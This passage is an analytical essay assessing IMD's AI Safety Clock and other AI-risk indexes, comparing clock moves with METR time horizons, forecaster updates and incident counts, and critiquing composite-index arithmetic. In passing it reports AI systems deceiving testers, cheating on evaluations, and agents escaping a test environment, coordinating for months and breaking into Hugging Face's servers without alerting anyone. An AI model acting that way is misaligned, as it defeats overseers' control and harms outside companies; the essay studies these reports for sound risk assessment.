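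The best argument for including the layoffs is that they show companies handing decisions to AI. IMD points out that Amazon cut 14,000 middle managers, whose work is planning, reporting and deciding. But these people lose their jobs because the AI does what the employer wants, which is the opposite of the clock's scenario. The chip deals are indirectly relevant, since more computing power lets companies train stronger models later. It's hard to see why the nationality of a robot's manufacturer should affect whether anyone can control the robot.

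Possibly none of these four items influenced the setting. The March article also reviews six months in the AI industry, and IMD may have included the layoffs only because they would interest its business readers. The article doesn't separate the developments that moved the clock from the ones it mentions in passing.

### What happened to the good news

On the clock's page, IMD still quotes Wade as saying that effective regulation could "slow down or even reverse" the clock's progress. By that standard, events in the six months before March 2026 should have given IMD some reason to move the clock back. IMD reported that the European Union was enforcing the first comprehensive AI law, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's revenue. The American standards agency NIST had begun work on standards for AI agents. OpenAI had released models that check content against safety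 rules, and Anthropic had published a new set of principles for Claude.

IMD acknowledged that safety research had "matured", then turned to the remaining risks. It discussed European enforcement under a heading about the widening divide between Europe and the United States, which made a development that lowers risk sound like part of a bad trend. It never said that any safeguard had held the clock back. The two-minute move could therefore be three minutes forward and one back, or two minutes forward and none back.

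IMD may have had a good reason to give the European law little weight. The law exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where IMD thinks the danger is growing quickly.

IMD treats some safeguards as evidence of danger. Among the six agent products in its September 2025 article, it praised one from Salesforce as the gold standard for "trust and control", described one from ServiceNow as a control tower, and credited one from Nvidia with large-scale monitoring. It presented all three as signs that agents were spreading, which they are, but they also help companies supervise the agents. IMD doesn't indicate that it lowered its estimate of the risk to account for this.

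Safety research has a similar problem. Researchers discovered the deception by o1 and the planted thoughts because they were looking for such problems. Publishing test results doesn't make a model more deceptive. If laboratories did twice as much testing, they would probably find more alarming behavior, and a team that collects such findings would have more reasons to move the clock forward even though the world was taking more care. Learning that a model deceives its testers is a good reason to raise an estimate of risk, but the clock's movement would then reflect new knowledge of the danger rather than an increase in it.

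### Why has it only moved forward?

The simplest explanation for all four moves going forward is that the risk rose throughout. Between September 2024 and March 2026, companies released much more capable models, agents went from demonstrations to ordinary products, and the American government removed rules. Four is also a very small number of moves. Even if forward and backward moves had been equally likely, all four would have gone forward by chance one time in sixteen, and hardly anyone following AI then would have thought the odds were even.

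Alternatively, IMD's method, which relies heavily on news, may pick up advances more readily than safeguards. Companies announce new agents in press releases, but when a safety team prevents an accident, there is usually nothing to report. Regulators also work slowly, and a law may make headlines years before anyone knows whether it works.

The panel that sets the Doomsday Clock relies on judgement, and it has turned the clock back. According to IFLScience, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, the furthest it has been, after tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union eased and the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Nothing comparable has happened to reduce AI risk since IMD launched its clock, so the fact that IMD's clock has never moved back is weak evidence of bias.

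Another difference is that countries can dismantle warheads, while companies rarely make their best models worse and can't take back a model once they have released it for anyone to download. At the launch, IMD listed new models, chips, agents, robotics and weapons as forces that push the clock forward, and regulation and responsible behaviour by companies as forces in the other direction. For the clock to move back, those safeguards would have to outweigh all the technical progress since the previous setting. That may describe the danger accurately, but it means the clock could keep moving forward through a period of fairly good regulation.

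IMD could help settle the matter by publishing a positive or negative score for each item. The first explanation would look much more plausible if European enforcement had a substantial negative score that the other items outweighed, and the second would look much more plausible if the safeguards all scored zero.

IMD could also run an experiment in which two groups of experts read the same six months of news, with every mention of a safeguard removed from one group's copy. If both groups chose the same time, safeguards would evidently have no effect on the clock in practice. Or the team could apply its method to the autumn of 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety. IMD treats the revocation of that order as a reason to move the clock forward, so the signing should have been a reason to move it back.

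It would also help if IMD said in advance what would move the clock back. It has named signals that could prompt the next forward move, but none for a backward one. At the end of the March 2026 article, IMD considers only whether the clock "stabilizes or moves closer to midnight". Its next announcement should be informative, because there has been both bad and good news since March. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recounts a serious incident at OpenAI and promises by leading companies to let outside evaluators in.

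### Midnight in August 2028?

After several forward moves, readers may try to work out when the clock will reach midnight. At the average pace since the launch, 0.61 minutes a month, the remaining 18 minutes would take about 29 and a half months, which gives the August 2028 date.

Intelligibberish's blog post *The AI Safety Clock* (2026) warns that if the pace continues, "we reach midnight around 2028". This estimate contains two mistakes that largely cancel out. The post dates the clock's launch to early 2025, which makes the period too short, and it counts the move from 29 to 18 minutes as nine minutes instead of 11.

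The date looks less impressive if we repeat the calculation for each earlier announcement and for September 2026, when the page still showed 18 minutes.

| Date of calculation | Minutes moved since launch | Months since launch | Projected midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 3 | 3 | February 2027 |
| February 2025 | 5 | 5 | February 2027 |
| September 2025 | 9 | 12 | December 2027 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 18 | August 2028 |
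| September 2026 | 11 | 24 | December 2029 |

While the clock went from 26 minutes to 18, the projected midnight moved almost three years further away. Projecting from only the latest move, two minutes in six months, would put midnight in September 2030. All these dates come from the same few settings, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

IMD's description of the clock also rules out the calculation. IMD says that the clock doesn't predict dates, and it has never claimed that the minutes are equal. A straight line also assumes that the hands will keep moving forward, but IMD says that regulation could reverse them. Even if the line were right, it would only show when uncontrolled AI could be dangerous, and a disaster might never follow.

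IMD has nevertheless encouraged people to treat minutes as distances. In December 2024, it called three minutes "a major bump" on the grounds that the whole clock covers only an hour. Wade wrote in Time that the clock ticks closer to a potential doomsday "every day", but it moves only when his team decides to move it. The team has no fixed timetable and has promised only to update the clock regularly or when events require it. Each month without a move pushes the projected midnight back by more than two and a half months, regardless of what happens in AI during that month.

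## Do the clock's moves match other measures of AI risk?

IMD's clock has moved in the same direction as other measures of AI risk, but the size and timing of its moves match them poorly. While IMD was moving the clock towards midnight, AI agents became able to complete much longer tasks, some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, and companies disclosed serious incidents. The shared direction proves little, because almost anything that rose during those two years would share it, so size and timing are a better test.

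### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimate of what AI agents can do by themselves. It explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs an AI agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

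The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

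| Date | Minutes to midnight | A leading model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | GPT-4o | 5–9 minutes | 3–18 minutes |
| February 2025 | 24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| March 2026 | 18 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first three estimates come from METR (2026), and the fourth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Cotra (2026). The first figure is too low for the clock's launch date, because GPT-4o was already four months old and better models existed. METR also corrected a calculation error between the two publications, which adds some uncertainty to the last step.

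From February to September 2025 the horizon grew 3.6-fold, and IMD moved the clock four minutes. From September 2025 to March 2026 the horizon grew 3.4-fold in slightly less time, but IMD moved the clock only two minutes. The moves also differ as a share of the minutes left before each one, at 17 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second.

But equal multiples of task length might not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so the step from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less impressive than it looks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily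 with each multiple, so the two later steps remain about equal.

Errors in the human task times matter less for this comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth from one model to the next.

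The last estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6, is the least reliable because it ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5's figure is exactly right, the growth since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 18-fold. If it was near 1.5-fold, progress slowed sharply and a smaller move of the clock was appropriate.

IMD might also have good reasons not to follow METR. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are more self-contained than real work and have clearer criteria for success. IMD's team watches how businesses use AI, so it could reasonably see less progress than METR does. IMD also takes into account weapons and regulation, which METR's time horizon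 leaves out.

The horizon has kept growing since March. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

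### When forecasters changed their minds

A few well-informed people have forecast when AI will match the best human researchers. They explain what surprised them, so we can check whether the clock moved most when they were most surprised.

It seems to have done the opposite. On 20 August 2025, a month before the clock's biggest move, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, with no very large jumps. He had seen fairly strong arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was a little over two hours.

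Cotra's forecast, by contrast, soon seemed too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and on 5 March she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Eleven days later IMD moved the clock by two minutes, half as far as in September. Neither forecaster's experience supports the idea that September's news was twice as bad as March's, though two forecasters are not a representative sample.

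The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made a bigger revision to its forecasts on 10 November 2026. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think so, though previously even the one who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

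The main reason for the change was new evidence from METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Häggström (2026) reports in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, took METR's findings to show that AI has raised the rate of AI progress at Anthropic by about 70 per cent.

Cotra rounded this up to a near-doubling and worked out what would follow if the acceleration continued smoothly. The rate took about a year of progress to double. At twice the speed, the next doubling would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. These periods add up to one year, after which AI would in theory be infinitely capable. Cotra calls the calculation naive, because there must be some limit to how efficient software can become, but she expects that limit to be very far off.

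IMD doesn't appear to have moved the clock since then. A month is a short time to respond to METR's Anthropic findings, so the lack of a move in November means little by itself.

The forecasts and METR's measurements are also not fully independent. The AI Futures Project relied on METR's findings, Cotra works at METR, and IMD's team follows news about both. A mistake by METR could therefore affect the measurements, the forecasts and the clock, so their agreement does not rule out such a mistake.

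### Counting incidents

Reported incidents should, in principle, be closer to the clock's subject than task lengths are, because they involve actual failures. But the count depends on which incidents companies know about and choose to disclose.

The disclosures of 2026 show that the dates can mislead. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced further breaches by its own models. A count by date of disclosure would put both companies' cases in September, while a count by date of occurrence would have to add Google's case to May four months late. According to Tang, OpenAI admitted in its report on the July incident that its models had cheated before, and the problem came to light only when they harmed an outside company.

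A simple count also gives a chatbot's bad advice the same weight as an attack on another company's computers, and it tends to rise as more people use AI, even if each system becomes safer. Changes in the count would therefore be weak evidence for or against the clock.

### Why rising together proves little

The correlation coefficient is the usual measure of how closely two series move together. It is 1 when they fit a rising straight line perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Across the clock's settings of February 2025, September 2025 and March 2026, the minutes it had moved since its launch have a correlation of 0.98 with METR's time horizon, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally.

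That correlation is weak confirmation, because an irrelevant measure predicts the clock about as well as the abilities of AI do. The age of a child born on the day IMD launched the clock has a correlation with the clock's movement of 0.99 for the same three settings and 0.98 for all five. The child's age, the abilities of AI and the clock all rose steadily over the period.

Comparing only the order of the values is even less informative. IMD has moved the clock only forward, so any series that never falls, such as a child's age or the number of films ever made, will put the five settings in the same order.

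The four-minute and two-minute moves are more informative than the overall rise because comparing changes instead of levels removes the shared trend. But five settings give only four changes, and METR's figures in the table allow a good comparison for just two of them. The minutes are also only ordinal, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt that the clock follows AI's abilities closely, but it isn't conclusive.

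### The signals IMD chose and the July 2026 incident

A prediction is a stronger test because nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome. IMD came close to making one in March 2026, when it listed signals for the clock's next move: agents running across organisations with little oversight, models that plan further ahead or coordinate with other AI systems, and a bigger role for AI in military decisions and infrastructure.

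Four months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of AI agents during a test. In Tang's account, a model left its test environment to get at the answers and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company that runs a website where developers share models. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none of them tried to alert a human. Millar adds that the agents had coordinated over several months to break out and called themselves a "collective".

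Coordination is the clearest match with IMD's list. IMD was interested in coordination because it could expand AI's ability to act independently in complex environments, and these agents used it for that purpose. This is true even if agents running on one company's model are seen as copies of a single system, rather than the "other AI systems" IMD wrote about.

The signal about oversight fits less well. The agents acted for months without effective supervision and reached a second organisation's computers. IMD was probably thinking of agents that businesses deploy on purpose, whereas OpenAI meant to confine these agents to a test. Still, agents that escape supervision seem at least as relevant to a clock about uncontrolled AI as agents whose owners have stopped paying attention.

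It is harder to judge whether the models showed long-term strategic planning, because a campaign lasting months could consist of many short attempts. METR spent six days investigating the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The military signal doesn't apply.

The incident therefore met one of IMD's signals and nearly met another. But IMD's page still showed the same setting on 5 September, at least five weeks after the disclosure. If IMD has announced nothing since, it had gone more than four months without responding by early December.

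IMD didn't promise that one signal would be enough to move the clock, and it may have thought that good news balanced the bad. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling on the American government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having external evaluators permanently on site, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon followed. Readers can't tell whether these promises kept the clock at 18 minutes unless IMD says so.

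### Real-time tracking and occasional moves

IMD says on its web page that its dashboard tracks "real-time information". The public sees only the setting, which IMD has changed at intervals of about three months, 69 days, 206 days and 178 days. If the hands haven't moved since March 2026, the current interval became the longest in early October. Readers can wait more than half a year to learn the team's view of a development it may have known about within minutes.

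Other organisations update more often. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added measurements to its series on 15 dates, while IMD moved the clock twice. METR's series isn't real-time either, but METR doesn't claim it is. Each evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, and it skips some models. The AI Futures Project published its revised forecasts five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

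IMD could reply that a slow, deliberate indicator is less likely to overreact, and the summer of 2026 provides some support for this. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack and a resignation at Anthropic had captured public attention by September. An indicator that followed the headlines would have jumped in July, before METR had finished its investigation and before Google and OpenAI disclosed the other incidents. It might also have jumped for the wrong reason, since Cotra considers METR's later findings about Anthropic a much bigger update about AI risk than the attack, although they make a less dramatic story.

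Quick reactions to measurements can be just as misleading. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard set-up. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A clock moved because of the higher figure would soon have needed correcting. Even without cheating, the longest horizons are uncertain, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

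These are good reasons to wait a few weeks for the facts, but they explain IMD's behaviour less convincingly, because IMD has reacted quickly before. DeepSeek's models shocked financial markets in January 2025, and IMD moved the clock on 25 February, citing DeepSeek among its reasons. It is hard to see why IMD should need much longer to respond to hundreds of agents breaking into another company than it did to respond to a cheap Chinese model.

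The Bulletin reviews its clock every year, so when the board left the hands at 90 seconds in 2024, readers knew that it had considered the year's events and decided against a move. IMD has no timetable for reviews. When its clock stays at 18 minutes, readers can't tell whether the team has judged the July incident unimportant, is still considering it, or hasn't held a review. A dated note on the clock's page saying that the team had reviewed the setting and left it unchanged would remove the doubt.

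## How does a clock turn scores into minutes?

IMD publishes neither scores nor a rule for converting them into minutes, so outsiders can't check its arithmetic. INHUMAIN.AI does publish scores for *The AI Doomsday Clock*, and they don't lead to the time it shows. In February 2026 it set the clock at eight minutes to midnight. On an ordinary 60-minute dial, the same scores would give 18 minutes. (The match with IMD's setting is a coincidence.)

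This clock is useful only as an example of the arithmetic. INHUMAIN.AI attributes it to a "risk assessment team" and names no one. In February 2026, INHUMAIN.AI gave the Doomsday Clock's current setting as 90 seconds, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had changed it to 89 in January 2025 and to 85 in January 2026. The eight scores may also be wrong, but anyone can check the arithmetic based on them.

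### Building a composite index

The standard guide to combining scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries, but the method also applies to clocks. Four of its ten steps matter most for a clock: choosing the components, normalising them, weighting and aggregating them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

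Choosing an index's components should start from a definition of what it measures. The OECD warns against using whatever data exist and against mixing causes with results. For example, an index of how well countries innovate shouldn't add research spending to the number of new products, because the spending is an input meant to produce them.

Normalisation puts the components on a common scale. A common method is to measure how far each value lies between the lowest and highest values:

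normalised value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The result runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on which values the maker assigns to the two ends of the scale. For example, one of INHUMAIN.AI's factors is the share of AI investment that goes to safety research. INHUMAIN.AI gives this share as 0.8 per cent and, a few lines later, as 0.27 per cent, and says that a share of 5 per cent would move the clock back. If 5 per cent gets the safest score of 1 and zero gets the most dangerous score of 10, then 0.8 per cent scores 8.6 and 0.27 per cent scores 9.5. If 1 per cent were enough for the safest score, 0.8 per cent would score only 2.8. INHUMAIN.AI gave the factor a 7 without explaining what a 7 means, so the team probably chose it by judgement.

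The next step is to decide how much each component counts and to combine them. The usual rule is a weighted sum, in which x₁, x₂ and so on are the normalised scores and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The main alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as powers:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With equal weights, this means multiplying the n scores together and taking the nth root.

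In both formulas, a weight works as a rate of exchange between components, though people usually think of it as a measure of importance. In a weighted sum, if one component has a weight of 0.3 and another 0.1, a one-point fall in the first offsets a three-point rise in the second. Choosing equal weights also sets exchange rates, and it can treat subjects quite unequally, because a subject that the maker splits into four components counts four times as much as a subject with one.

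For some indexes, theory helps with these choices. Gross domestic product combines haircuts with steel, but market prices provide the weights, and economists have long debated when to correct them. For many other indexes, the maker can choose almost everything. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls these "mashup" indices and complains that users often believe they have scientific status. He suggests that the World Bank's index of business regulation could take its weights from data, by checking which regulations have actually affected investment and growth. The maker of an AI clock can't do the same, because the catastrophe it warns of has never happened, so there are no past cases to show whether, say, weak regulation matters twice as much as public ignorance.

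### When should a low score offset a high one?

In a weighted sum, a good result on one component makes up for a bad result on another, however bad it is. The OECD illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6. Both total 24, although life in them would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives the first country a stronger reason to work on its weaknesses. Raising one of its 1s to a 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while raising a 6 to a 7 would increase the second country's by only 4 per cent.

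High scores are good in that example but bad on a risk clock, so the effect is reversed. A geometric mean of danger scores gives extra influence to the lowest one, so a single low score can hide several high ones. Whether this is appropriate depends on how the dangers are related.

If the components are separate sources of harm, a fall in one should offset an equal rise in another. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country 3 billion dollars a year and AI-written malware costs it 5 billion. The total is 8 billion, and it stays the same if one cost falls by a billion and the other rises by a billion.

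If a disaster requires all the components at once, multiplying their scores is the natural choice, because a low score then pulls the result down more than it would if the scores were added. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and it goes out without oxygen however much fuel there is. IMD reasons the same way when it argues that a clever AI poses little risk if it can't act on the world. On a scale that starts at 1, though, even a completely absent component can't bring the result down to zero.

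If any one component could cause the disaster alone, low scores elsewhere shouldn't help, just as five locked doors don't secure a house with a sixth door open. The highest danger score should decide the result, or at least dominate it. One step toward this is to reverse the scores so that high means safe, then take their geometric mean, which a single unsafe component will drag down.

A weighted sum also can't represent dangers that make each other worse, as IMD thinks its three dimensions do. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which four air pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

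A geometric mean can also have strange consequences. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, to a geometric mean so that a strong result in one area would no longer fully make up for a weak one in another. Ravallion calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents of income per person in Zimbabwe and at almost 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. The UN apparently hadn't intended any of this. It would have found out by calculating a few of these values before it published the index, and a clock's maker could do the same.

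### Recomputing the eight minutes

*The AI Doomsday Clock* has eight factors, each with a score from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

| Factor | Score | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons proliferation | 8 | High |
| AI alignment progress | 7 | High |
| Regulatory coverage | 6 | Medium |
| Compute concentration | 9 | Medium |
| Safety research funding | 7 | High |
| Public awareness | 6 | Low |
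| International cooperation | 8 | High |
| Corporate safety commitments | 5 | Medium |

INHUMAIN.AI adds these scores up to get 56 out of a possible 80, or 70 per cent, and equates that with 11:52 pm. It says a total of 80 would be midnight, but doesn't explain how any other total becomes a time. The weights don't affect the result, since 56 is the plain sum of the scores.

If the dial covers an hour, 70 per cent of the hour has gone, leaving 18 minutes. That calculation slightly overstates the danger, because each factor scores at least 1 and the total can't fall below 8. The score is 48 points above that minimum, out of a possible 72. That is two-thirds of the range, which leaves 20 minutes.

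The weights are given only in words. If high, medium and low mean 3, 2 and 1, the high-weight scores, which add up to 30, contribute 90 points. The medium-weight scores add up to 20 and contribute 40, and public awareness, which has a low weight, contributes 6. The total is 136 out of a possible 190, or about 72 per cent, which leaves 17 minutes. Other weights wouldn't change this much. If only the four high-weight factors counted, their average score of 7.5 would give 15 minutes. Equal weights would give 18, and any weights that respect the order of the labels would give a time between 15 and 18 minutes.

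The geometric mean of the scores is 6.9, which leaves about 19 minutes. Subtracting each score from 11 turns it into a safety score. The geometric mean of the safety scores is 3.8, equivalent to a danger score of 7.2, which leaves about 17 minutes.

Repeating the calculation under different assumptions is a simple form of the test that the OECD recommends as its seventh step. The aim is to find out how much the result can vary and which choice causes most of the variation.

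| Calculation | Share of maximum | Minutes to midnight on a 60-minute dial |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 70% | 18 |
| Total measured from the lowest possible | 67% | 20 |
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 72% | 17 |
| Geometric mean | 69% | 19 |
| Geometric mean of reversed scores | 72% | 17 |
| Every score one point higher | 80% | 12 |
| Every score one point lower | 60% | 24 |

None of these calculations gives eight minutes. On an hour-long dial, that would take a total of about 69, which is 13 points more than the sum of INHUMAIN.AI's own scores.

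A shorter dial would work if each minute were worth three points. The total is 24 points short of 80, so the clock would stand at exactly eight minutes to midnight. The safest possible world, with a total of 8, would be at 24 minutes to midnight. This rule is simple enough that the team may have used it, but they may also have picked eight minutes because it looked right. Past totals would help show which, but INHUMAIN.AI lists only past times, which were ten minutes in October and November 2025, nine in December, and eight in January and February 2026.

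The unstated conversion therefore changes the result by ten minutes, while the weights change it by about one. INHUMAIN.AI says that it publishes its methodology and scoring "in full", and it publishes much more than IMD, but it leaves out the conversion rule, which matters most to a reader who sees only the clock. Eight minutes to midnight looks like 87 per cent of an hour gone, but the underlying scores come to 70 per cent.

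Errors in the scores also matter more than the weights. A one-point error in one factor moves the clock by only 45 seconds, and independent errors would partly cancel out. But the same people probably scored all eight factors, and if they were one point too pessimistic on each, the clock is six minutes too close to midnight.

The weights could still determine which way the clock moves next. Suppose regulation improves by one point and safety funding gets worse by one point. The unweighted total stays the same, but with a weight of 2 for regulation and 3 for safety funding, the clock moves about 20 seconds towards midnight.

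Ravallion found that few makers of composite indexes publish tests of this kind. Those who do often report only that two versions of the index are highly correlated, which can be misleading. The World Bank shares out cheap loans among poor countries using a composite index that gives governance extra weight. This index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but Ravallion estimated that the extra weight changed the allocation by at least 20 per cent for 31 of the 77 countries.

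On an hour-long dial, most of the formulas above agree to within a few minutes, but they all use the same eight factors, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean the result is sensible.

### Counting the same danger twice

Some of those factors overlap. INHUMAIN.AI cites the lack of binding international rules in its reasons for the scores on autonomous weapons, regulatory coverage and international cooperation. A single treaty could therefore improve all three. Safety funding and alignment progress are also related, because the funding pays for research that is supposed to produce the progress. They are an input and an output, like research spending and new products in the OECD's example.

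When two components measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. The OECD advises against relying on correlation alone to find such cases. In its example from an index of electronic business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but might still represent different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Makers can't determine from statistics what each component is for, so they have to decide that themselves.

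The clock's history raises a similar problem. INHUMAIN.AI gives the developments behind the moves in December and January, but doesn't say which of the eight scores they changed. It lists the same kinds of development among those that would move the clock closer to midnight in future.

Public awareness is also an odd component because ignorance of AI doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. INHUMAIN.AI argues that an uninformed public can't hold regulators to account, but if so, awareness matters mostly through regulation, which already has a score. A series of terrible accidents might also raise awareness, which would count toward moving the clock back just as AI was becoming more dangerous.

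Because awareness counts toward the total, a catastrophe could also happen before the clock reaches midnight. INHUMAIN.AI describes midnight as a catastrophe from which recovery is doubtful, but the total can reach 80 only if every factor is at its worst. If people understood the danger perfectly and the other seven factors all stood at 10, the total would be 71, almost seven minutes short of midnight on an hour-long dial.

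Six of the eight factors are safeguards that may be missing: alignment research, regulation, safety funding, public awareness, international cooperation and company commitments. The other two, autonomous weapons and the concentration of computing power, are closer to being hazards. Whether concentration is a hazard is debatable, since a handful of large companies may be easier to regulate than hundreds of small ones. On an hour-long clock, the two hazards' average score of 8.5 would give nine minutes to midnight, and the six safeguards' average of 6.5 would give 21. The choice of components can matter about as much as the hidden conversion.

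None of INHUMAIN.AI's factors directly measures how capable AI is, whereas all three of IMD's dimensions do. A much more powerful model would affect INHUMAIN.AI's total mainly through the alignment score, if the team decided that safety research had fallen further behind.

Adding scores for missing safeguards to scores for hazards can produce absurd results. In 1990 there were no laws on advanced AI, no international agreements, no company commitments, hardly any safety research or money for it, and little public awareness. The same method, applied literally to that year, would give each of the six safeguards a 10 and each of the two hazards a 1. The total would be 62, closer to midnight than the 56 of February 2026, even though the AI of 1990 couldn't have threatened anyone.

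A missing safeguard matters only if there is something to guard against, so multiplying the hazards by the missing safeguards gives a more reasonable answer. For 1990, the hazards are at 10 per cent of their maximum and the missing safeguards at 100 per cent. The product is 10 per cent, which puts the clock at 54 minutes to midnight. For February 2026, 85 per cent times 65 per cent is about 55 per cent, which gives 27 minutes. The team could avoid the absurd result without multiplying, by giving a missing law a low score when there is nothing to regulate. But every safeguard's score would then depend partly on the level of hazard, and the factors would overlap even more.

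### Running out of room

A score with a maximum eventually has little room to rise. INHUMAIN.AI already gives the concentration of computing power a 9 out of 10, so that factor can add only one more point, however concentrated the industry becomes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had the same problem as its clock neared midnight, and it began counting in seconds instead of minutes.

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, by the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson, shows progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a percentage. It measures what AI can do, not the risk it poses. Thompson counts a machine as AGI only if it matches an average person in practically every field, including physical tasks. He keeps a dated list of developments with a reason for each change in the percentage, but he assigns no fixed number of points to any milestone, so the percentage is his own judgement.

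Thompson's figure was 92 per cent in March 2025, 94 in July, 95 in September and 96 in November. It reached 97 in January 2026. By June he had listed five more advances in robotics, all marked 97 per cent. One was a system that could cook a dish in more than 20 steps and crack an egg with one hand. The scale uses whole numbers and had only three points left, so he could hardly have given each advance a point.

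In July 2026 Thompson moved his countdown to 98 per cent after Google DeepMind released a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. The robot screwed in a light bulb in 36 per cent of attempts, and Thompson says his test of assembling IKEA furniture is still unmet. The last two points must cover all the remaining progress, which may be harder than what the previous two covered. He keeps a separate checklist for superhuman AI, which he now updates more often than the countdown.

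The figure also depends on how Thompson defines AGI. He quotes three people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in spring 2026 that AGI had arrived. Thompson kept his countdown at 97 per cent because he requires physical abilities that many other definitions leave out.

The Bureau of AI's Overlord Index avoids a hidden conversion by showing its score out of 100 instead of as a time. But like a clock, it has a maximum, so the score could reach a point where it can't rise any further.

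A maker could keep the clock and move it by a fixed share of the time remaining. If each step removed a quarter of that time, a clock at eight minutes would go to six, then four and a half, then just under three and a half. It would never reach midnight, but the steps would soon become too small to see. Another option is a scale with no maximum, though a clock's maker would have to give up midnight to use one. A price index can rise from 100 to 200 and then to 400, and METR's time horizon can grow from hours to weeks, without anyone redrawing the scale.

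## What do AI safety indexes and dashboards measure?

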